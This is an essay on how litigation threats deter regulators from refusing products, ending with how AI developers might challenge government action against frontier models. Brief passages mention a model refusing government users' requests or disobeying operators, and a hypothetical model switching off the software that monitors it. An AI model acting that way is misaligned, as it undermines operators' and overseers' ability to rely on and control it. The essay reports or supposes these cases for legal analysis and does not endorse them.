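Suppose the NRC's staff think there is a chance q that Tarn's reactor is unsafe. This model and its numbers are only an illustration. Refusing an unsafe reactor prevents a harm, H, while refusing a safe one loses its benefit, D. If refused, Tarn sues with probability s. A suit places a burden c on the agency in staff time and legal work. The agency loses the suit with probability w, which adds a further burden R in damage to its reputation and extra work. The regulator weighs all of these on one scale, so it gives a burden on itself the same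 weight as an equal amount of harm to the public.

If the regulator approves the reactor, its expected loss is qH. If it refuses, its expected loss is (1 − q)D + s(c + wR). It therefore refuses when

q > (D + s(c + wR)) / (H + D)

If H is 100, D is 25 and nobody sues, the regulator refuses any reactor that it thinks has more than a 20% chance of being unsafe. If s is 0.8, c is 5, w is 0.3 and R is 50, each refusal carries an expected litigation burden of 16, and the threshold rises to 32.8%. If the suit takes more work, so that c is 15, the threshold is 39.2%.

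Suppose the staff think there is a 30% chance that Tarn's reactor is unsafe. The public's expected loss is 30 if they approve it and 17.5 if they refuse, so they ought to refuse. But the litigation cost of 16 raises the total for refusing to 33.5, so they approve it. Tarn doesn't need a good case to have this kind of chilling effect. Even if the company were certain to lose, the agency would still have to pay c to defend itself, and the threshold for refusal would be 23.2%.

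The threat of a suit over an approval has the opposite effect. If approving the reactor carries an expected litigation cost of 10, because Tarn's neighbours might sue, the threshold falls from 32.8% to 24.8%. The net effect therefore depends on the difference between the two threats, and a refused company can usually get into court more easily than the people whom a bad approval would harm.

Patent law offers an example of this imbalance. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette examines a theory that the US patent office grants too many patents because only rejected applicants can appeal its decisions to the specialist patent court. She finds the theory elegant but too simple, partly because courts also decide in infringement suits whether granted patents are valid.

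The model of the NRC is too simple as well. Officials may care much more about a reactor accident than about a lawsuit, because people would die and the public would blame them. The model also assumes officials can only approve or refuse, but a regulator worried about a lawsuit can ask for more data. Under approval regulation the product stays off the market in the meantime, so fear of a lawsuit may lead to delay rather than a dangerous approval.

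### Chill and correction

A fall in refusals can be good. Suppose the staff overlooked half of Tarn's tests, and would have put the chance that the reactor is unsafe at 10% if they had read them all carefully. If the prospect of a lawsuit makes them read the rest and approve the reactor, the threat has corrected a mistake.

If courts can tell good refusals from bad ones, the threat of a lawsuit deters bad refusals more than good ones. Suppose the agency in the model loses 10% of the time when its reasoning is sound and 80% of the time when it is poor. The threshold is then 26.4% for a well-reasoned refusal and 48.8% for a badly reasoned one. The agency still issues slightly too few sound refusals, but it has a much stronger reason to avoid unsound ones. The cost of defending a suit, c, deters both kinds, because the agency pays it whether or not the refusal was right.

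To show a chilling effect, researchers have to show both that an agency refused less after being sued and that the refusals it no longer made would have been justified. Few studies attempt to show the second.

### The car-safety agency

The most cited example of an agency retreating from the courts is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which lost *State Farm*. Congress created its forerunner in 1966 to make carmakers adopt safety technology they would not have developed themselves. Mashaw and Harfst report in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that the agency lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. The defeats included its two most ambitious rules, on automatic crash protection and antilock brakes. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, which the agency could hardly supply for technology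 nobody yet used.

Courts could block a rule over even a small fault. In the crash-protection case, *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the court rejected most of the carmakers' arguments but sent the rule back because NHTSA had not described its crash-test dummies precisely enough. By the mid-1980s, Mashaw and Harfst say, the agency had largely given up writing rules and relied on recalling defective cars, which it had successfully defended in court.

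Coglianese (2013, *Testimony of Cary Coglianese*) told a Senate subcommittee that the timing does not fit this explanation. NHTSA issued an average of 56 rules a year in the four years after its defeats in 1972, slightly more than in the four years before. Its proposals for new rules fell sharply only after October 1974, when Congress overrode an unpopular rule that kept some cars from starting until the driver buckled up. NHTSA's budget had also been shrinking since 1972, and by the mid-1970s it had already written a standard for almost every part of a car.

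Coglianese also doubted that the courts were enough of a threat to make NHTSA retreat. He found 23 court decisions on the agency's rules since 1967, which suggests that any given rule had about a 2% chance of ending in one. NHTSA won 61% of these cases outright. After *Chrysler*, it needed only about nine months to reissue its rule with a better description of the crash-test dummies.

Mashaw and Harfst replied in 2017 that the agency faced few lawsuits because it had stopped doing anything worth suing over. It faced 17 suits over its rules in its first 20 years and only seven in the next 30, none of them from a major carmaker. Most of its later rules required features that carmakers were already fitting or planning to fit. Counting rules misses this change, because a rule that forces an industry to redesign its cars counts the same as one that changes almost nothing.

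The dates make it hard to believe that the defeats of 1972 paralysed the agency, but Mashaw and Harfst make a convincing case that it became less ambitious. It is less clear how much of that was due to the courts. Even Mashaw and Harfst call the lull in rulemaking between 1986 and 2002 "massively over-determined". Political appointees had little enthusiasm for the agency's work, the White House delayed its proposals, and a powerful committee chairman in the House blocked attempts to revive it.

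Recalls resemble refusals more closely than rules do, because in both the agency acts against a particular company on particular evidence. In the 1970s, courts let NHTSA treat a car as defective if enough of its safety-related parts had failed, even if no accident had resulted. The number of vehicles recalled rose from about 15 million in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980. This increase roughly fits the model, in which an agency that expects to win has less reason to hold back. But as Coglianese notes, the totals include recalls that manufacturers started themselves. Recalls that NHTSA initiated over defects rose only briefly after its court victories and then declined for several years.

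### MetLife and Grayscale

Some agencies have changed course after losing a single lawsuit. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of American regulators that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, can place a financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's failure could endanger the economy. It designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential for this supervision in 2013 and the insurer MetLife in December 2014.

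MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation, which was an adverse decision by the council rather than a refusal. The council's guidance had said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. Collyer found that the council had dropped this step without acknowledging the change, and that it should have considered what the designation would cost MetLife. The government abandoned its appeal in January 2018, under President Trump. By the end of that year the council had rescinded the other three companies' designations too.

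The council made four designations of this kind in about a year and a half and appears to have made none in the twelve years since. The lawsuit may have strongly deterred the council, but other things changed too. GE Capital had sold much of its business to escape supervision. The first Trump administration disliked designations and adopted guidance in 2019 that made them harder. President Biden's officials reversed that guidance in November 2023 and still designated no companies, so party politics can't be the whole explanation, although they had only about a year left in office. The council may also have run out of obvious candidates after the first four.

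The Grayscale case is more relevant because it began with a refusal, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects people's money rather than their safety. Between 2018 and March 2023 the SEC rejected more than 20 requests from stock exchanges to list funds that would hold bitcoin. It said the exchanges had not shown that they could prevent fraud and manipulation. Meanwhile it allowed funds that held bitcoin futures, which are contracts to trade bitcoin later at an agreed price.

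Grayscale, an investment company that wanted to turn its bitcoin trust into a listed fund, sued the SEC in June 2022. In August 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the SEC had not adequately explained why it treated two similar products differently. The SEC did not ask the court to rehear the case, and in January 2024 it approved Grayscale's fund and those of ten other applicants, most of which had not sued.

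Gary Gensler, the SEC's chairman, voted with the majority in a 3–2 decision. He said that, given the ruling, he felt approval was "the most sustainable path forward", and stressed that the SEC was not endorsing bitcoin. The court had not ordered the SEC to approve anything, so the agency could have tried to write better reasons for refusing, or reconsidered the futures funds.

This is an unusually clear case of a regulator giving up a refusal because of a lawsuit. Whether it was a chilling effect depends on whether the refusals were justified. If the SEC had no good reason to treat bitcoin funds differently from futures funds, the lawsuit corrected a mistake. If bitcoin funds were too easy to manipulate, it might have been better for the SEC to stop approving the futures funds.

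Other regulators have been more stubborn. The NRC refused Honeywell a second time, and the FDA kept refusing flavoured e-cigarettes while losing in the Fifth Circuit.

### When the government may have to pay

American agencies rarely have to compensate a company for an unlawful refusal. Many investment treaties, however, let a foreign company seek compensation from a government before an arbitration tribunal. Iberrakene, Lopez Forero and Renard (2026), writing for the Banque de France, warn that this financial risk may hold back climate policies. Where such a treaty applies, R in the model could include an award of hundreds of millions of dollars.

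*Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?* (Berge and Berger, 2019) collects examples from earlier research. After the Swedish energy company Vattenfall began a claim against Germany, Hamburg's government gave it a more favourable permit for a coal-fired power station. Guatemala reversed a decision to close the Marlin mine, reportedly for fear of an expensive claim. But El Salvador refused Pacific Rim a gold-mining permit and held out when the company claimed compensation. The president at the time indicated that he would rather pay than grant the permit. The tribunal dismissed the claim in 2016.

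A claim against one country can also discourage others from adopting similar rules. The tobacco company Philip Morris brought claims against Uruguay and Australia over their rules on cigarette packaging. New Zealand was considering plain packaging in 2013, but its government openly acknowledged the legal risk and waited. It brought in the law in 2016, after Australia had defeated the claim, which suggests that the deterrent effect can fade once a government wins. In *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (2020), the political scientist Carolina Moehlecke looked for the same pattern across many countries. She found that while the disputes were pending, governments were less likely to adopt the kinds of tobacco rule that Philip Morris had challenged, but the effect was limited.

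*Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty* (Moehlecke et al., 2023) uses investor claims to examine how international supply chains limit what governments can do. A government may also give way because it fears losing a company's business, whatever it thinks of the legal claim.

Officials sometimes admit that the threat of a claim held them back. According to a submission by Tienhaara, New Zealand's former climate minister has acknowledged that possible treaty claims were part of the reason the country did not phase out oil and gas production more aggressively. Such admissions are useful because court records don't show policies that were never adopted. But a politician may also find it convenient to blame a treaty for a policy that was unpopular for other reasons.

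Researchers may have picked individual examples because something dramatic happened in them. To avoid this problem, Berge and Berger compared 855 investor claims against 112 countries between 1990 and 2017 with the environmental rules those countries adopted. Of the claims, 133 challenged environmental measures. Neither facing a claim nor losing one reduced countries' environmental regulation overall.

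The average combined opposite results from different countries. States with especially capable bureaucracies adopted fewer environmental rules while they faced pending claims, and states with weak ones adopted more. Berge and Berger had expected the decrease, because a capable government is more likely to have lawyers check a proposed rule before it goes ahead, but the increase surprised them. Their later version of the work, *Do investor-state dispute settlement cases influence domestic environmental regulation?* (2021), also concentrates on state capacity.

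If the result holds for individual agencies, hiring more lawyers might make a regulator more cautious about refusing. Berge and Berger suggest that some of this caution may be sound risk management. Their method looks for effects only in the countries that faced the claims, so it would miss any effect of the case against Australia on the delay in New Zealand.

### Do lawsuits slow agencies down?

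American scholars have argued for decades about "ossification", the idea that court review and other procedures have made it too hard for agencies to write rules. If that were true of agencies generally, it would be evidence that the threat of a lawsuit stops them from acting.

The best-known tests have found little sign that the threat of a lawsuit makes regulators less willing to refuse. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, studied every federal agency actively writing rules between 1983 and 2006. They found that agencies could issue a sizeable number of rules fairly quickly, and that procedural constraints might even speed rules up, though this effect might fade or reverse for proposals pending for a long time. According to Coglianese, agencies that faced a lot of litigation produced rules slightly faster than others.

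That last result does not show that lawsuits make agencies faster, because an agency with a large legal staff and an urgent programme may both write rules quickly and attract many suits. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee 2012) goes further back, covering 1950 to 1990, and again finds only weak evidence of a serious or widespread problem.

Richard Pierce, who also defends a strong duty to give reasons, objects in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) to the study's data, its period and the way it measured the problem, and says that nothing in it contradicts the theory. Mashaw and Harfst raise a related objection, that the statistical studies can't show an agency writes too few rules because they have no baseline for how many it ought to write.

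Case studies have the opposite weakness. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) points out that when several things might have delayed a rule, a single case cannot show which did. The article is mainly about White House review of rules, but the same problem arises with courts, as the MetLife case illustrates.

A more basic reason not to apply these findings directly to refusals is that delay has the opposite effect on public safety. When an agency delays a safety rule, companies can carry on as before and the public is less protected. Delay in approving a new reactor or drug protects the public for the time being, at the expense of the company and anyone who would have benefited from the product.

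### English councils

Lawsuits might also make public bodies better at their jobs. Platt, Sunkin and Calvo (2009), in *Judicial Review Litigation as an Incentive to Change*, looked at 149 English councils between 2002 and 2005. They compared the number of judicial review challenges each council faced with its rating of zero to four stars from official inspectors. The average council faced five challenges a year, but one faced 103 in 2002.

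Councils that faced more challenges tended to have lower ratings. This suggests that people sue badly run councils more often, although lawsuits could also make a council worse by diverting its staff. But among councils that faced the same number of challenges in a year, those where the number had recently risen tended to have higher ratings. Platt and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a sign that an unexpected rise in litigation prompts a council to improve.

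The second result has another possible explanation. Suppose two councils each face ten challenges this year, but one faced five last year and the other ten. The study's model predicts a higher rating for the first council. The sudden increase may have led that council to improve, or it may already have been better run last year and so faced fewer challenges then. The model allows for lasting differences between councils but cannot rule out this kind of year-to-year change. The researchers warn that something else may have caused both the rise in litigation and the better ratings.

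Their 42 interviews, mostly with council officials, make the optimistic reading more plausible. Some officials welcomed court rulings for settling what the law required. In 2003, for example, the High Court held that the London borough of Hillingdon had misunderstood its duties to young people who had come to Britain alone as child asylum seekers, and staff there were glad to have a clear answer. But the ruling brought no extra money, and many other councils reclassified such young people without giving them much more help.

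The study has limited relevance to safety regulators, because many of the challenges came from people whom a council had denied housing, care or schooling. The link between challenges and low ratings was strongest in education and weaker in housing. No link appeared in planning, where developers contest refusals of permission to build, although there may have been too few cases to detect one. Platt and colleagues suggest that some planning challenges come from people who object to too much regulation, and a reactor company whose application was refused would make the same objection. A higher rating also does not show whether a council had become more or less willing to refuse developers.

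### Permits to build on wetlands

The most relevant statistical study is Canes-Wrone (2003), *Bureaucratic Decisions and the Composition of the Lower Courts*. It covers permits from the Army Corps of Engineers, which decides whether developers may build on many wetlands in the United States. The study examined 18,331 of the Corps's decisions between 1988 and 1996 to see whether they varied with the politics of the judges who might review them.

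An increase of one standard deviation in how liberal the lower federal courts were reduced by 14% the chance that the Corps would grant a permit. The Corps seems to have anticipated what the courts would do, without having to lose a particular case first. Liberal judges were presumably more sympathetic to environmentalists' objections.

The study mostly supports the model. If an agency refuses more permits when it expects judges to favour environmentalists, it probably refuses fewer when it expects them to favour developers. But the study does not show which of the extra refusals were justified, so it cannot show whether the threat of a lawsuit deters justified refusals or unjustified ones. Wetland permits are also more routine than decisions on new kinds of reactor, which attract far more attention from politicians and the press.

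### Britain changes its telecoms appeals

Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 replaced merits appeals against Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, with judicial review by the Competition Appeal Tribunal, partly because of concern about how appeals affect a regulator. In the model, the change should reduce w, and probably c as well, since Ofcom no longer has to defend every part of its judgment.

Ministers argued that merits appeals were slow and costly and gave large companies a reason to litigate whenever a decision went against them. Ofcom supported the change. The dispute over Sky's sports channels, for example, lasted more than five years. In March 2010 Ofcom ordered Sky to offer its two main sports channels to rival broadcasters at regulated prices. The tribunal ruled against Ofcom in 2012, the Court of Appeal reopened the matter in 2014, and Ofcom dropped the order in November 2015.

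Telecoms companies opposed the reform, saying that the tribunal had corrected real errors. The government had good evidence that appeals took a long time, but much less evidence that fear of appeals had stopped Ofcom from making justified decisions. Regulators' own accounts of their caution deserve some weight, but regulators also have an interest in facing weaker appeals.

If merits appeals had made Ofcom more cautious, it should have become bolder after the 2017 reform. Nobody seems to have measured whether it did, and the comparison would be difficult because Ofcom's decisions vary a great deal from year to year and most of the contested ones concern prices and competition rather than refusals. The legal change may also have been smaller than it looks, because the Court of Appeal had already said in 2008 that judicial review was flexible enough to take account of the merits, as EU telecoms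 law then required.

### Counting refusals that nobody issued

Researchers can count the refusals that a regulator issues, but not the ones it would have issued if nobody could sue. A refusal that the threat of a lawsuit deterred may appear in the records as an approval, a licence with conditions, another request for data, or an application that the company withdrew, all of which also happen for good reasons.

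Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications. It thinks 30 of the products have more than a 32.8% chance of being unsafe and another 15 have a chance between 20% and 32.8%. With the numbers used earlier, it would refuse 45 products if companies didn't sue and 30 if they did. In the second case, an outsider would see 30 refusals and 70 approvals but couldn't identify the 15 approved products that the regulator had wanted to refuse.

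The number of refusals could even rise as the regulator becomes more lenient. If companies notice the leniency, they may submit products they would once have withheld. If 20 of these are so poor that the regulator still refuses them, it would issue 50 refusals in total, more than it would have without any lawsuits. A researcher who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that the threat of litigation had made the regulator stricter.

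Court records are no more reliable. A regulator that stops issuing any refusal it might lose in court will win nearly all its cases, which could look like proof that it has no reason to fear lawsuits. Accidents sometimes expose a bad approval, but they are rare, and the regulator may have approved the product through an honest mistake rather than from fear of a lawsuit. Other kinds of pressure can also prevent a refusal, as when FAA managers overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request without any lawsuit.

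One alternative is to ask officials. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states about obstacles to making rules. A similar survey could ask reviewers whether they had ever softened a refusal because they expected a lawsuit. Some would not want to admit it, and others might sincerely describe their caution as good judgment.

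Internal files would probably be better evidence. If an agency recorded what its technical staff recommended before its lawyers became involved, researchers could see how often the staff recommended a refusal and the agency decided otherwise. They could then ask independent experts which of those recommendations had been justified.

Differences between courts offer another test. Before June 2025, an e-cigarette maker based in Texas usually had access to a friendlier court than one based in Virginia. If the FDA had refused similar products less often when the maker was based in Texas, that would be good evidence that the threat of a lawsuit deters refusals, but nobody appears to have made the comparison.

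## What could an AI developer sue over?

As of December 2026, no American authority licenses frontier models, so none can refuse a licence. A developer can still sue over a law that requires it to disclose information or prohibits its model from doing certain things, or over a government's decision to stop using its products. AI companies have brought suits of both kinds. The European Commission can already act to take a model off the market, and several bills in Congress would give the American government a similar power.

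### Who can stop a model

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get approval before they release a general-purpose model. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce developers' duties under the Act. Under Article 93 it may ask a developer to comply with those duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

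A developer would have two months to challenge a withdrawal in the EU courts. The Commission might object that Article 93 provides only for a "request", and that the courts review only acts with binding legal effects. The developer would reply that the Commission can fine it for ignoring the request, which seems the better argument. If the Commission imposes a fine, the judges may cancel, reduce or increase it, but they cannot replace the Commission's judgment on the withdrawal itself with their own.

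The Act is less clear about how much evidence the Commission needs. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 doesn't repeat that phrase for withdrawals, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would argue that the Commission can't need less evidence to have a model withdrawn than to ask for changes to it.

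Authorities can also stop a model under laws unrelated to AI safety. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The company then added privacy notices and an age check and restored the service within a month, much sooner than any court would have ruled.

American states mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar and applies from January 2027. An earlier version of the New York bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version doesn't. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly finds that state bills that mirror industry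 practice have passed, while more demanding ones have failed.

The proposals in Congress became much stronger during 2026. A bipartisan draft in June relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto over models, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. In July two of its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which added emergency orders. According to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, the Secretary of Commerce could use them to suspend or restrict a model, even one the developer used only internally. The penalty for disobeying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day.

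The July bill would also let a developer fight an order by requesting an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The developer could then go to the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and appeal to the D.C. Circuit, but it couldn't seek a more favorable court in Texas, as an e-cigarette maker can.

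By early December Congress had three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None of them is law. One is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

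Of these, the MONITOR Act comes closest to the way the FDA treats drugs, so a stay would do little for a developer whose model was refused. If the final law followed the drug statute, the developer would also have to prove that its model was safe. An emergency order is more like grounding an aircraft. The government has to justify the order, and the model may already be earning money, so the developer would try hard to get a stay.

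A developer may not need to sue if a missed deadline lets it release its model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposal under which a federal centre would evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block any of them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed centre would let models through without deciding that they were safe.

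### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The biggest lawsuit by an AI developer against a government so far is over the US military's use of a model. Anthropic's contract terms barred the Department of War (the Pentagon) from using Claude, Anthropic's model, for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to relax those terms. The Department declared the company a supply-chain risk and excluded Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the Department.

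Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two different laws. In late August a federal judge in San Francisco called the measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). The judge barred the administration from enforcing them and found that it had punished Anthropic for protected speech (CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*).

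Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one in its other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had excluded Claude because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Department considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. The two courts disagreed about why the government had acted.

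On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The case did involve a judgment about risk, but the Department feared that Claude might refuse to work when the military needed it, not that it was too dangerous for public use. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on its model than the government did, whereas a developer whose safety case was rejected would be fighting limits the government wanted.

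### Does the government have the power?

A developer would do best to first ask which law lets the government stop its model. If it is an old and general statute, judges will interpret it for themselves, and the Supreme Court's tariff ruling suggests they will require clear wording before accepting that it grants a sweeping power. An administration might, for example, use export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, so no court decided whether the export statute authorised it.

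The government's best answer is that Congress sometimes uses broad words on purpose. The 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit case covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. The majority held that this covered the restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into Claude. In its petition, Anthropic objects that this reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

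Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling even though Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. That criticism has some merit because the words around "otherwise manipulate" mostly describe attacks. The industry group CCIA also complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a risk.

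Judges may also interpret a national-security law more broadly than a consumer-protection law that a civilian regulator had stretched to cover AI. If a law expressly let a regulator refuse models, developers would be left with narrower arguments, such as that a particular model isn't advanced enough to need approval.

### Evidence and procedure

Even if the regulator has the power, a developer could still argue that it lacked good reasons for using it. Katsas found "ample support" for excluding Claude. Anthropic admitted that it trained the model to refuse some tasks, and the model had refused requests from government users more than once. The company and the Department had also argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. For the majority, it was enough that these facts left the Department unsure whether Claude would work as intended, even though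 they didn't show that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

A safety regulator could use the same reasoning to refuse a model that had sometimes disobeyed its operators. A developer would answer that Anthropic had conceded most of the facts. A regulator has a weaker record when it predicts behaviour nobody has yet seen, though judges tend to defer to predictions at the frontiers of science if the regulator explains them.

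Procedure may be easier for judges to assess. The 2018 law generally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but lets the Department postpone both in urgent national security cases. The D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. Anthropic maintains that the Secretary skipped steps Congress required.

The AI Act has a similar exception. The Commission should normally give a developer at least ten working days to comment before acting against its model, but it can shorten this period if the matter is urgent. Regulators will often consider a dangerous model urgent, sometimes rightly. But the German state of Hesse lost the Biblis case partly because it hadn't let RWE comment first, and a regulator that shortened the period when it could have waited would give the developer an easy argument.

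### State laws and federal law

A developer whose system is rejected by a state regulator might argue that federal law overrides the decision. But Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so there is little federal law for the state's decision to contradict. In December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

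A new federal statute could change this, depending on its wording. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The revised bill would not override stronger state laws.

Developers can also argue that a state may not regulate AI for the whole country. A company is unlikely to train a separate model for New York, so a refusal there could affect users everywhere. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. A state that refused a model only for its own residents would therefore have a good defence.

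Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued three states over AI laws. On 9 April 2026 it challenged a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people (Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, 2026). The Justice Department joined the suit, alleging that the law made companies discriminate by race and sex (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*).

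Within three weeks, xAI had a pause in enforcement, though the court had not ruled on any of its arguments. Colorado's attorney general joined the company and the Justice Department in asking to suspend the court's deadlines, and a magistrate judge ordered that the state would not enforce the law until the court had ruled on xAI's request to block it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the order also protects companies from penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after that ruling.

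### Is a model speech?

The free-speech claim is potentially the most powerful, because it could reverse the burden of proof. It goes back to a 1995 lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department had told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish the program's source code, the version that programmers write and read.

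In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein. They reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, as mathematicians use equations. The licensing rules were therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, and these rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadlines or court review.

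*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The full Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in 2000 before the court ruled again. The opinion also covered only code that people can read. A frontier model consists largely of billions of numbers that nobody can read, and no developer publishes them to explain an idea the way Bernstein did with his code.

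Two better arguments are that a model's answers are speech and that a developer's choices in building it are speech. In its lawsuit against Colorado, xAI argues that every choice it makes in developing Grok is expressive, starting with the selection of training data (PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*).

Courts have not settled either question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. A year earlier, in a case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company expresses anything when it leaves decisions to an AI tool. Meta, TikTok and Google raised a related argument about personalized feeds, and in August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California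 left the state's restrictions in place (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, promptly bring the decision before a judge, and prove that the film is not protected speech. If a developer persuaded a court that releasing a model is speech, a law that kept every model off the market until its developer proved it safe would fail all three requirements unless Congress added safeguards.

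The government would reply that it is judging a model's capabilities rather than the content of its output. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that Chicago could require permits for large events in its parks without following *Freedman*, because the permits did not depend on what anyone planned to say. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the justices unanimously upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market. They assumed the law affected speech but deferred to the government's predictions about national security.

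The reply is strongest when a regulator objects to something a model does, such as disabling the software that monitors it, and weaker when the regulator objects to information in the model's answers. Instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous, but they are also text, and a developer could argue that the regulator had banned the text because of its content. A developer that won on this point could sell the model itself, whereas Amarin's free-speech victory let it talk about an unapproved use of its drug.

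Neither of xAI's other two suits has produced a ruling on whether a state may stop a model. One concerns a California law, AB 2013, that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, he found "a distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win on its speech claim.

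He applied the milder standard for commercial speech, which covers what companies tell customers about their products. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) urged that court to uphold transparency laws like this one, although the institute exists to defend free speech. A safety regulator could probably require developers to hand over test results under the same standard, even if it could not stop them from releasing a model.

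The other suit challenges a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect and almost three months after the governor signed it. In September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because of xAI's delay, and did not discuss whether the company was likely to win. xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

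All three of xAI's suits challenge general laws that legislatures passed, not a regulator's finding that a model is unsafe. Of the four cases, only Anthropic's is about a decision against a particular company's model, and it concerns a customer's needs.

### Property

A developer could seek money under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A company that spent billions of dollars training a model might argue that a refusal had destroyed its property.

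A developer that claimed a rejection had taken its property without compensation would probably lose. In 1979 the Supreme Court let Congress ban the sale of eagle feathers, including feathers that owners had acquired legally before the ban, partly because the owners could still keep them. In 1992 the Court said that people who own goods for sale should expect that new rules might make them worthless. A developer that trained its model after Congress had required approval would have an even weaker claim, because it would have known that the regulator might refuse.

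The claim would be much stronger if the government seized a model's weights, or published secrets that a developer had put in its safety case after being promised confidentiality. In California, xAI argued that even a summary of its training data would reveal trade secrets. The judge accepted that such details could be secret in principle, but xAI had not shown what was distinctive about its own data, so the claim failed as pleaded (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*).

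### One refusal, two standards

Suppose Congress passes an approval law that puts the burden of proof on developers. Calder, an invented company, applies to release a model that writes software inside other companies' systems. In its safety case, Calder claims that the model will not switch off the software that monitors it. The model never did so in 3,000 simulated tasks.

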